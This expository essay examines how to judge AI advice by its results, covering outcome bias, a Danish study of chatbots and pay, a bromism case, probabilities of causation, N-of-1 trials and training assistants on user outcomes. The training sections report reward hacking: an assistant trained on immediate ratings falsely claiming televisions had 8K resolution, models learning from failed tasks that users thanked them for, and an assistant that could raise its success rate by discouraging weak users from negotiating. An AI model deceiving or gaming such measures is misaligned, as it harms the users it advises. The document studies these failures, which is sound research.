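People find it hard to ignore luck even when they know about it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to judge other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but kills 8% of patients. In some versions the operation succeeded, and in others the man died. The students knew everything relevant that the doctor had known, so the result gave them no further evidence about whether the decision was sensible. They still rated the doctor's thinking higher when the man lived.

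Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. They found it with gambles for money too, where students also judged a choice more favorably if the rejected option would have turned out badly. Those who were asked said they shouldn't consider the outcome, but they did anyway.

Outcome bias is different from confounding, which misleads people about what the advice caused. In the heart case, the operation did save or kill the patient, and the mistake is to judge the decision by that one result instead of by the known odds. So even someone who knew what would have happened to a user without the advice might still misjudge the advice.

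A process measure avoids this by judging the advice or the decision without waiting for the result. Return loss is one example. Experienced negotiators could also rate an assistant's advice about a raise before they know whether the user got it. A developer can get such scores within days, and they contain much less noise than the results do.

But every process measure depends on a theory, and return loss depends on the theory that people earn nothing extra, on average, for taking risks they could have diversified away. Someone who knows more than the market about a company will therefore look like a bad investor. The size of the loss also depends on how well the analyst expects the stock market to do. In the example above, if the analyst expects the fund to earn only 3 points more than cash, and lowers the expected return on the single company's shares to match, the return loss falls from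 3 points to 1.5.

The measure also doesn't show whether someone is taking too much risk. Suppose a couple need their savings for a house deposit next spring, and an assistant tells them to move all the money from the bank into an index fund. That advice is reckless, but if they follow it, their return loss will be zero.

There is also some circularity here. Gupta suggests that the assistant's preference for index funds may come from Reddit, where many users favour them for the reasons that finance professors give. An assistant that has learned a theory will score well on a measure based on it, even if the theory is wrong. Researchers therefore still need results to test the theory, such as decades of returns on diversified and undiversified portfolios, but they don't need to wait for each user's results.

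Advice can also look worse when judged by theory than when judged by results. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several language models to recommend stocks. The models suggested undiversified portfolios, mainly of companies getting a lot of media attention. The returns were not significantly better or worse than expected for the kinds of stock the portfolios contained, so someone who looked only at returns might see nothing wrong. AI doesn't always steer people towards index funds, either. When investors on Mezzi hadn't mentioned a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds, but someone who asks for stocks may well get them.

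### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

No formula gives the pay rise someone should expect, so a study of pay has to use actual earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* for Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers and office clerks. They studied chatbot use at work in general, not advice about pay. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered a survey about their use of AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

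Chatbot users earned more than similar people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage their use. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% for other users. But in the monthly records, the whole gap already existed before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how the groups' pay changed after the launch. The estimates were close to zero, and they rule out an average effect larger than 2% after two years. The study found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. It could still have missed a 1% rise, which most workers would welcome.

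Users' pay had been growing slightly faster than other people's before ChatGPT, so the researchers also subtracted this earlier trend. Suppose users' pay had long been growing by an extra half a percentage point a year. After two years, a plain difference-in-differences estimate would be 1 point even if chatbots had no effect on pay, and subtracting the trend would reduce it to zero. This correction assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

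As another check, they used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies. This resembles the use of random invitations in the Bob Emploi trial, except that employers didn't set their policies at random. The results were again close to zero.

The workers' own reports are much more positive. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and provided training, 28% of workers used them every day and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings even among people who reported saving that much time, though one might expect saving more than a tenth of a normal working day to raise pay noticeably.

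The workers may have overestimated the time they saved, or the savings may be real but not affect pay. Of the users, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, and their employers may not have noticed or rewarded the extra work. Some may also have been happy with an easier job at the same pay. When asked directly about earnings, 97.7% of users said chatbots had made no difference. Their answers match the pay records, and saving time does not necessarily raise pay.

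Difference-in-differences can't detect an effect that users and non-users share. If chatbots had raised everyone's pay by 3%, the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is unlikely, partly because 99.5% of non-users also reported no effect on their pay and the 11 occupations' share of total earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%.

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, compared whole occupations instead of users and non-users, and found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's launch in the occupations most exposed to AI. This comparison can pick up benefits that a whole occupation shares. But anything else that affected earnings in those occupations at the same time would also look like an effect of AI, and the comparison doesn't show whether the people whose pay rose were using AI.

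Humlum and Vestergaard found one change in the Danish records. By December 2024, chatbot users had become more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. The two groups had not been diverging before ChatGPT's launch, which the researchers take as a sign that the link is real and doesn't just reflect restless people liking new tools. But they accept that it could run in either direction. Chatbots may help people change occupation, or people who have just changed may use a chatbot because they are still learning the job. The survey recorded chatbot use in late 2024, after many of the moves, so the second explanation would also produce no difference before the launch.

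The earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. This difference is weak evidence that AI raised their earnings, because people often change occupation for better pay. Comparing them with people who made similar moves without a chatbot would be more useful.

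## One person's result and the chance that the advice caused it

The Danish pay records can rule out a large average effect of chatbots on pay, but they can't show whether a chatbot caused a particular worker's raise. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person without the advice, so the best available answer is usually a probability, which in a few unusual cases is close to 100%.

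### A man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no history of mental illness who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, began hallucinating and tried to escape. The doctors detained him for his own safety, gave him fluids through a drip and treated him with risperidone, an antipsychotic drug.

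As he improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3). He recovered over a three-week hospital stay. The doctors phased out the risperidone before he left, and he was still well two weeks later.

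Bromide almost certainly made him ill. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common in the early twentieth century, when many medicines contained bromide, but it became rare after American regulators ended that use between 1975 and 1989. The man's new acne, unsteadiness and unusual thirst fit the diagnosis, and they are hard to explain otherwise in someone with that much bromide in his body. His recovery would be weaker evidence by itself, because he was taking an antipsychotic and had several vitamin deficiencies that may have affected him too.

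The evidence that ChatGPT led him to take bromide is weaker, because the doctors never saw his conversation. He told them he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, though they suspect this referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what chloride can be replaced with, its answer included bromide. The answer noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. So ChatGPT could have given him the idea, but he had already decided to give up chloride and might have found bromide some other way.

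The answer also depends on what the chatbot's advice is compared with. Without a chatbot, he might have searched the web and bought bromide anyway. If the chatbot had warned him that bromide is poisonous, he would have been much less likely to buy it.

ChatGPT caused the illness only if bromide made him ill and he wouldn't have taken it without ChatGPT. Suppose there is a 99% chance that he would have stayed well without bromide, and a 60% chance that he wouldn't have taken it without ChatGPT. The chance that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT is then about 0.99 × 0.60, or 59%. The 60% is a guess, and a blood test can't make it more accurate.

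According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating illness. Those terms may affect who is to blame, but they don't change the chance that the man would have taken bromide without the chatbot.

### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, give this kind of figure a precise definition. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a result would not have occurred without some earlier event, given that both occurred. For someone who took advice and got a raise, it is

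PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | got the advice, Y(1) = 1),

where Y(1) and Y(0) are again the results with and without the advice.

Two assumptions turn this into a simple formula. One is that there is no confounding, so the comparison group shows how the advised people would have done without the advice. The other is that the advice never prevents a raise, so everyone who would have got one anyway still gets it. Let p₁ be the share of advised people who get a raise and p₀ the share who would have got one without the advice. The difference between them is the share who owe their raise to the advice, so

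PN = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁.

In the invented pay example, 50% of the people who asked the assistant got a raise, and 48% would have got one without its advice. PN is therefore (50 − 48) ÷ 50, or 4%. Of the 500 people who asked and got a raise, about 20 got it because of the advice. All 500 took the advice and got a raise, so none of them can tell from their own experience whether they are among the 20.

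The 4% is an average, and knowing more about someone changes the figure. For a person in a strong position at work it is (62 − 60) ÷ 62, or about 3%, and for someone in a weak position it is (22 − 20) ÷ 22, or about 9%. The advice adds 2 percentage points to each person's chance of a raise, but the second person was less likely to get one without it. Likewise, the bromide diagnosis is so secure because hardly anyone develops bromism without taking bromide, which makes p₀ almost zero and PN almost 100%.

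Confounding can badly distort the calculation. A developer who used the 32% rate among people who didn't ask as p₀ would get a PN of 36% and credit the advice with 180 raises. The correct p₀ is 48%, which the developer can't observe but can work out by combining a randomised trial with ordinary records. The trial shows that 40% of people get a raise without advice, which would be 800 of the 2,000 people in the example. The records show that 320 of those 800 didn't ask. The other 480 must have asked, so the advice caused 20 raises.

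Tian and Pearl use the same subtraction in an invented lawsuit about a Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the simple formula gives a PN of only 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who didn't. If none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died, going by the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000. The 28 people who died without taking it account for all of those deaths, so both people who took the drug and died would have lived without it, and PN is 100%. The people who chose the drug looked unusually safe because the terminally ill patients had all avoided it.

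### Advice that can also cost someone a raise

The assumption that advice never prevents a raise is often doubtful. Someone whose manager was about to offer a raise might follow the advice, demand too much and get nothing. Suppose the advice prevents a raise for 50 of the askers and causes one for 70 others. 500 people still get a raise and the average effect is still 2 points, but 70 of the 500, or 14%, get it because of the advice.

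Without this assumption, the success rates give only a range:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ (the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁.

The lower limit is zero if the advice reduces the success rate. In the pay example, the chance that the advice caused a given person's raise is between 4% and 100%. For it to be 100%, the advice must have prevented raises for all 480 people who would have gotten one without it, and produced raises for 500 of the other 520. Nobody would believe that, but the success rates alone can't rule it out, even in a perfect trial.

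Records that also show whether each asker was in a strong or weak position lower the upper limit from 100% to 69%. Of the 700 askers in a strong position, only 280 would have gone without a raise if they hadn't had the advice, so it can have caused at most 280 of that group's 434 raises. Even if it caused all 66 raises in the weak group, the total would be 346 of 500. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to narrow such ranges when researchers know only some of the causal relationships.

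Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a product "more probably than not" caused an injury. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the injury to be more than twice as common among people exposed to the product. If there is no confounding, doubling the rate guarantees a PN of at least 50%. But the formula gives only a lower limit, so a smaller increase doesn't rule out that the product probably caused the injury.

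### Trials in a single person

Someone who wants to sleep better can sometimes learn more by running an experiment on themselves. Suppose an assistant suggests giving up coffee after noon. The person divides the next 12 weeks into six pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which week to follow the advice. If the advice does nothing, the chance that they will sleep better in the advised week of all six pairs is only 1 in 64. If they instead tried the advice for one week and compared it with the week before, their chance of being misled would be 1 in 2.

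In an N-of-1 trial, one person switches between treatments several times. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* (Konigorski, Ried‐Larsen and Schmid, 2026) explains why a single switch isn't enough. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as the end of a stressful project, could account for the difference, and people who seem to respond to a treatment the first time often don't respond the second time.

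These trials work best when the effects of the advice appear and wear off quickly. Otherwise, a bad night caused by last week's coffee could count against this week's advice. Leaving the first day or two of each period out of the analysis can help. The problem also has to last long enough to study, and the review *N-of-1 trials* warns against using the method for illnesses that clear up by themselves or rarely cause symptoms.

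Many of the results people care about most don't meet these conditions. A negotiation over a particular job offer happens once. A couple who have made up can't go back to the argument and try again without advice, and someone who has learned to negotiate keeps the skill during later periods without advice.

Single-person trials, where possible, can correct firm beliefs. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports on 60 people who had stopped taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, each person was due to have four months of statins, four of dummy pills and four of no pills, in random order. They scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 without pills, 15.4 with dummy pills and 16.3 with statins.

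These people were right that taking the pills made them feel worse, but the drug itself caused little of this. About 90% of the increase in symptoms also occurred with dummy pills. The timing of the symptoms didn't help identify the cause, because they came on and faded in much the same way with both kinds of pill. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes two participants whose symptoms hardly depended on pills, though both had blamed statins. Six months after the trial, half of the 60 participants were taking statins again.

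Advice about coffee has no placebo, so the experiment described above measures the effect of the advice together with the effect of expecting it to work. Alternating between two equally plausible suggestions would give a fairer comparison.

In *A Series of Personalized Melatonin Supplement Interventions for Poor Sleep* (Butler, Chandereng and colleagues, 2025), people with poor sleep alternated between two doses of melatonin and a dummy pill. They rated their sleep 3.13 out of 5 beforehand, 3.35 and 3.44 on the two doses, and 3.38 on the dummy pill. Ratings rose about as much on the dummy pill as on melatonin, but anyone who compared melatonin only with the weeks before it would have concluded that it worked. The participants' activity trackers showed no significant change in how long they slept.

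The trial also shows that one person can learn little about a small effect. A participant's sleep varied from night to night with a standard deviation of about 110 minutes. With 28 nights on each kind of pill, one person could reliably detect only a difference of about 80 minutes. Earlier trials had found that melatonin adds an average of 12 minutes of sleep. One person would need to alternate pills for about seven years to detect that, by the standard calculation. Konigorski and colleagues recommend combining many people's trials, which gives a good estimate of the average effect and can improve each person's estimate.

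Even after a careful trial, people may not act on the result. Goodwin, Chandereng and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Personalized Trial for Stress Management Compared to Standard of Care*, randomly assigned 212 stressed adults either to test meditation, yoga and brisk walking in a single-person trial or to use the three methods as they liked. People in the first group got a report on which method had worked best for them. Of the 81 who then chose a method, only 41 picked the one their report recommended. Stress fell by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale in the first group and by 0.31 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. People who followed their report did better, but they may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

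### What users learn from their own results

Most users decide whether to trust an assistant again by following its advice and seeing how things turn out, not by running an experiment. Jones and colleagues studied a much easier version of this task. Students learned to distrust an AI adviser that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answer after each question.

That result came from questions on which the students were confident and right. Two other experiments ended with a question the students were unsure about, which is closer to why people ask for advice. With feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still persuaded 61% of students, compared with 95% for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. Most students who got feedback followed the bad adviser again, but when then asked how likely they would be to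 follow it in real life, they gave it only 2.5 out of 7.

Trust in the AI also started high. In a further experiment with adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. An adviser that had been right only half the time persuaded 55%. People seem to need clear evidence of an AI's mistakes before they stop trusting it.

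People seldom get such evidence in real life. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late and depend on many other things. They tested people only with clear feedback or with none, so their experiments don't show how people respond to ambiguous results.

A calculation shows how little a user could learn from a raise, even by reasoning perfectly. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the assistant's advice is useless, leaving a 48% chance of a raise, or useful, making it 50%. After a raise, the probability that the advice is useful should go up from 50% to only

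0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.48) = 51%.

Ten raises in ten attempts would bring the probability that the advice works to just 60%. Of the people who follow useless advice, 48% will get a raise, and many of them will probably think the advice worked. If people trust an assistant until they see clear mistakes, results like these will seldom change their minds.

A severe harm can be hard to trace as well. The man with bromism arrived at the hospital blaming his neighbour, and at first he told the doctors that he wasn't taking any medicines or supplements. Paranoia was one of his symptoms, so he was an unusually poor judge of the cause. The doctors' early evidence was misleading too, because their standard blood test registered the bromide as chloride.

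## Training an AI on its users' results

A single user learns little about the advice from one raise, but a developer with millions of users could collect their results and train the assistant on them. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

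People usually compare answers before anyone has acted on them, so they have to guess how the advice would turn out. An assistant can influence that guess by sounding confident.

### Showing raters a simulated result

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training works better if raters see a result before rating the advice. They trained small language models to advise simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping setting, each customer wanted a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the model could see the full list of features.

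A larger model played the customers, made their choices and compared the service they got. In one version of the training, it made the comparison straight after the conversation. In the other, it first found out whether the product had the feature the customer wanted.

The researchers also gave each decision a score they call true utility. Buying a product without the feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when an $800 product would have been suitable scores 0.8.

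They then tested two assistants on 200 people, who each had a pretend shopping task. Chance decided which assistant each person got. (The user study and the training results below come from different models.)

| Shopping results | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
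| Real people: satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real people: satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real people: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they wanted. On average, the customers would have been better off buying nothing, yet their satisfaction was close to the maximum. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that televisions had 8K resolution. The real people were about equally happy with both assistants until they found out what they had bought.

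Confounding can't explain these differences, because the simulated customer's needs and the three products stay the same whichever answer the assistant gives. A developer can therefore see how the same customer would have done with different advice. But the simulator determines what effect the advice has. In the shop, it only had to check whether a product had a feature. To simulate a pay negotiation, it would have to predict how a manager reacts when an employee threatens to leave. If it overestimates how often managers give in, training will teach the assistant to recommend threats, and the simulated results will make those threats look effective.

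The method still helped when the assistant's own, weaker model ran the simulation, though the true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18. That is encouraging, but the task was easy. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) compared a language model's responses with those of people in past experiments by the website Upworthy. The model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect found in people. Calibrating them against human data closed the gap, so a developer would still need some results from real users.

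AI judges can be unreliable too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) put errors into answers and had a model revise each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. In cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, an AI judge preferred that revision just 54.6% of the time when a strong model had written the revisions.

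### Random answers as an experiment

Real results don't depend on a simulator, but they do depend on who is asking. We can write a user's result as

result = circumstances + effect of the answer + noise.

Here "circumstances" means how well the person would do on average without advice, and "noise" means luck, such as the manager's mood that day.

Language models usually choose each word at random from several likely ones, so two people who send the same message can get different advice. This creates a small randomised experiment. Suppose two users type the same question about a raise, and one of them has a rival job offer but doesn't mention it. The assistant can't take the offer into account, so both users are equally likely to hear "ask now" rather than "wait". For any two answers A and B, and a recorded conversation x,

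E[circumstances | A, x] = E[circumstances | B, x].

Among people with the same conversation, the average difference in results between those who got answer A and those who got answer B is therefore the difference in the answers' effects. Random sampling guarantees this as long as x includes everything that influenced the answer, such as the assistant's memory of earlier chats and the developer's hidden instructions. The employer in the wellness study could only have assumed something similar when comparing participants with non-participants.

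Noise remains, and averaging it out may take tens of thousands of users, by the calculation used for the Kenyan trial. Sampling also often changes only the wording of the advice. If the assistant says "ask now" to 99% of the people who send a certain message, its developer will learn very slowly whether waiting works better. The developer could learn faster by deliberately varying the advice.

### How the comparison becomes unfair

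Random sampling makes a comparison fair only among people with the same conversation, but developers may also compare scores across different users or topics. Suppose 1,000 users tell the assistant they are in a strong position at work and 1,000 say they are in a weak one. The assistant tells 80% of the strong users and 20% of the weak ones to ask for a raise now, and everyone else to gather evidence first. Both answers work equally well, with 62% of strong users and 22% of weak users getting a raise whichever answer they hear. Yet 54% of all the users who hear "ask now" get a raise, compared with 30% of those who hear "gather evidence". A reward model that didn't account for users' positions would wrongly score "ask now" 24 points higher.

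Meta had a similar problem with users' ratings of its chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) explains that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Reward models could therefore predict ratings from the topic instead of the quality of the answer. They also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Meta did not train directly on these predictions and used them only to help rank possible answers.

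Comparing versions of an assistant across months or subscription tiers has the same problem. A version released in January may look good because many firms give raises then. If only paying subscribers get the newest model, it may look good because subscribers have better jobs. Use of Meta's chatbots grew over the nine months after their launch, but *CharacterFlywheel* notes that new models weren't the only reason. To measure what a new model added, Meta randomly assigned some users to it and others to the current one, then compared the two groups over the same week.

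Users can also undo the randomisation. Many assistants let people ask for another answer, so a confident employee may keep asking until the assistant suggests requesting 20% more, while a cautious one may stop at 5%. Although each answer was random, the users chose which one to follow. The developer can restore a fair comparison by grouping users by the first answer they saw, even if they followed a later one. The Bob Emploi researchers similarly compared everyone they had encouraged with everyone they hadn't.

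The most serious problem may be that only some users report back. Suppose an assistant randomly gives 1,000 people a bold answer, which promises that they will succeed if they are confident, and another 1,000 a careful one. The bold answer makes people eager to share the news if they succeed and too embarrassed to reply if they fail.

| | Bold answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Got a raise | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |
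| Successful users who report back | 240 of 400 (60%) | 126 of 420 (30%) |
| Unsuccessful users who report back | 60 of 600 (10%) | 174 of 580 (30%) |
| Success rate among people who report back | 240 of 300 (80%) | 126 of 300 (42%) |

The bold answer appears 38 percentage points better but is really 2 points worse. The developer couldn't detect the error by comparing response rates, because 300 people report back in each group. Having more users wouldn't help either.

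A better approach is to pick some of the silent users at random and make a serious effort to reach everyone picked. Of the 700 silent users who got the bold answer, 160 got a raise, or about 23%. Once the developer knows this, it can calculate the overall rate as 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 23%, or about 40%.

Leaving out inactive users can mislead a developer, just as leaving out separated couples can. One of Meta's two main measures is the average amount of use among people who use a chatbot at all, which can rise simply because light users leave. The other measure, the number of people who use the chatbot, would then fall.

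Some users report successes that never happened. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed happy with. In one set of tests, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their task, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. People know whether they got a raise, but someone who follows bad pension advice may be grateful for it for decades before finding out it was bad.

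### Judging a new model by old results

By the time the results of career advice arrive, the developer may have a new model. It can still use the old results if it knows how likely each model is to give each answer. It gives every result a weight of

probability that the new model gives this answer ÷ probability that the old model gave it.

Suppose the old model said "ask now" to 800 of 1,000 similar users, and 320 of them (40%) got a raise. It said "wait" to the other 200, and 100 of them (50%) got one. The new model would say "ask now" only 30% of the time. Each "ask now" result therefore gets a weight of 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and each "wait" result gets 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. The estimated success rate of the new model is

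(320 × 0.375 + 100 × 3.5) ÷ 1,000 = 47%,

compared with 42% for the old one. This is a relative of the weighting that Murray and Hernán used for the placebo pills, but here the developer can calculate the probabilities from the models instead of estimating them from people's behaviour.

The estimate depends heavily on the 200 people who heard "wait", so the 1,000 results are about as informative as 390 unweighted results. The problem is far worse for complete answers. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 200-word answer, that answer gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, about 17,000, and a handful of users' results can determine the whole estimate. Developers can cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias, or group answers that give similar advice. They can't use weights to estimate the effect of advice that the old model never gave.

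Ozolcer and Bae (2025) show how this works on a small scale in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*. Seven students used an AI health coach and rated 280 of its 350 replies. To keep the weights manageable, the researchers considered only which tool the coach chose for each reply, if any, and whether it chose to be brief or detailed. They capped the weights at 50 and adjusted for students being more likely to rate some replies than others.

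They estimated that always using a tool, such as a web search, would score best on average but make the coach worse for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. The study had only seven students in four groups, so it demonstrates the method but provides almost no evidence about those groups. They also had to estimate the coach's original probabilities from its behaviour, so anything that influenced its choices but was missing from their data could bias the results. The students' ratings also don't show whether their health improved.

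Subtracting a baseline from each user's result can reduce the noise. The baseline is a prediction of that result from the conversation without the AI's answer. When evaluating a new model, the analyst can predict results for the answers that model would give and use the weighted records only to correct errors in the predictions. This doubly robust method worked in the pay example. With accurate predictions, it lowers the standard error of the 47% estimate from 3.2 points to 2.5.

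Baselines also help during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each result changes how likely the assistant is to repeat its answer, in proportion to

result − baseline.

Suppose a user in a strong position has a 61% chance of a raise, averaged over the answers the assistant might give. Without a baseline, training gives the assistant's answer a full point of credit if the user gets the raise. With a baseline of 0.61, a raise adds only 0.39 and a refusal subtracts 0.61, so the answer gets less credit for a success that was likely anyway. If the assistant gives two answers equally often, with success rates of 62% and 60%, the baseline lowers the variance of the training signal by about 61%, so training needs only about two-fifths as many users to learn which answer is better.

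The baseline doesn't have to be accurate, because it is the same for every answer to a given conversation and its errors cancel out on average. But it mustn't use anything that happened after the answer. For example, if the assistant talks someone out of negotiating, a baseline that takes into account that they didn't negotiate will hide the harm.

In mathematics, a developer can avoid predicting a baseline by having a model answer the same question several times and comparing each score with the average. This can also be done in a simulation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training a model to run a simulated business. The researchers could return to the same morning and continue in four different ways, with the same history and the same random events ahead.

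Nobody can return a real user to the morning before a negotiation, so the developer has to rely on other people's results.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Training a model on clicks is much easier than training it on pay raises, because people click on an advert within seconds and thousands of people can see the same text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

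Raw click rates would have been badly confounded, since a restaurant's advert may get more clicks than an estate agent's however well either is written. The researchers therefore used adverts whose advertisers had written several versions of the main text and kept everything else the same, including the picture and the intended audience. This gave them about 7 million pairs of versions, with at least 2,000 views of each version. They trained a reward model to predict which version in a pair had the higher click rate.

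This removes the most obvious confounders, but perhaps not all of them. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference within each pair to the text. That would be right if Facebook had randomly chosen who saw which version, but they don't say that it did. They say the tool that showed the adverts "automatically tests and optimizes". If it showed one version mainly to people who click a lot, that version would look better than it was.

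The pairs are also noisy. With 2,000 views each, a version with a true click rate of 3.2% would beat one with a rate of 3.0% only about 64% of the time. That may partly explain why the reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

The evidence that the training worked comes from a randomised trial. For ten weeks in early 2024, the researchers gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a similar model trained only to imitate good examples. The comparison included every advertiser, whether or not they used the suggestions. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). Any confounding in the training data can't explain this difference, because the researchers assigned the models at random.

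It is less clear how AdLlama raised the click rate. Advertisers who had it created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, and Facebook tends to show the versions that do best. Some of the increase may therefore have come from having more versions to choose from. The trial also measured clicks instead of purchases, which the researchers say are too rare to give a clear signal. (All of them were working for Meta when they did the research.)

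A randomised trial can show that training improved a measure, but not that the measure was worth improving. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "Love" reactions. In a randomised test, the most heavily trained version got 28% more of them. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

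Scoring advisers by results also gives them a reason to prefer easy cases. Suppose 2% of a surgeon's healthier patients and 10% of the sicker ones die. With 50 of each, 6% die overall. The surgeon can reduce the death rate to 2% by turning away the sicker patients, without getting any better at surgery.

Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery at each hospital, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states later named individual surgeons, and both adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who could tell that some patients were sicker than their records showed could still improve an adjusted score by avoiding them.

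In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used difference-in-differences to compare these two states with the rest of the country. They measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care the patients had needed in the previous year. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% less ill relative to those in other states. The same didn't happen among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away, so a general improvement in health is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier survey that the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

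Dranove and colleagues tested whether patients benefited by looking at everyone over 65 who had a heart attack, including those who never had surgery. Among those who had been in hospital the previous year, the share who went back with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was less clear. Other researchers had found that deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York, but they counted only patients who had the operation. The death rate among those patients can fall while sick people who no longer get surgery do worse.

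An AI assistant can't usually turn users away, but it can discourage them. In the invented pay example, 500 of the 1,000 people who asked for advice got a raise. Suppose the assistant persuades the 300 in a weak position not to negotiate, and none of them gets a raise. The success rate among people who negotiate then rises from 50% to 62%, while the number of raises falls from 500 to 434. Training on that success rate would reward the assistant for discouraging people. To avoid this, the developer should count everyone who asked for advice, as Dranove and colleagues counted everyone who had a heart attack.

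### Delay, privacy and consent

In 2026, researchers trained models on several kinds of feedback from real or simulated users, most of it quick to arrive. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on the messages people send after reading an answer, which often show that it was wrong or missed the point. Kongsilp's models also learned from immediate reactions. *DMRL* (2026) describes an advertising system that predicts long-term results from early ones, much as researchers plan to do with earnings in the Kenyan career trial. None of these systems learned from what happened in users' lives months after they took advice.

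*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast real events and scores its forecasts once the outcomes are known. The forecasts don't affect the events, so scoring them doesn't require knowing what would have happened without them. Judging advice does require this, because advice is useful only if it changes what happens. A model that forecasts well could still provide a good baseline for judging advice, for example by predicting who would get a raise without it.

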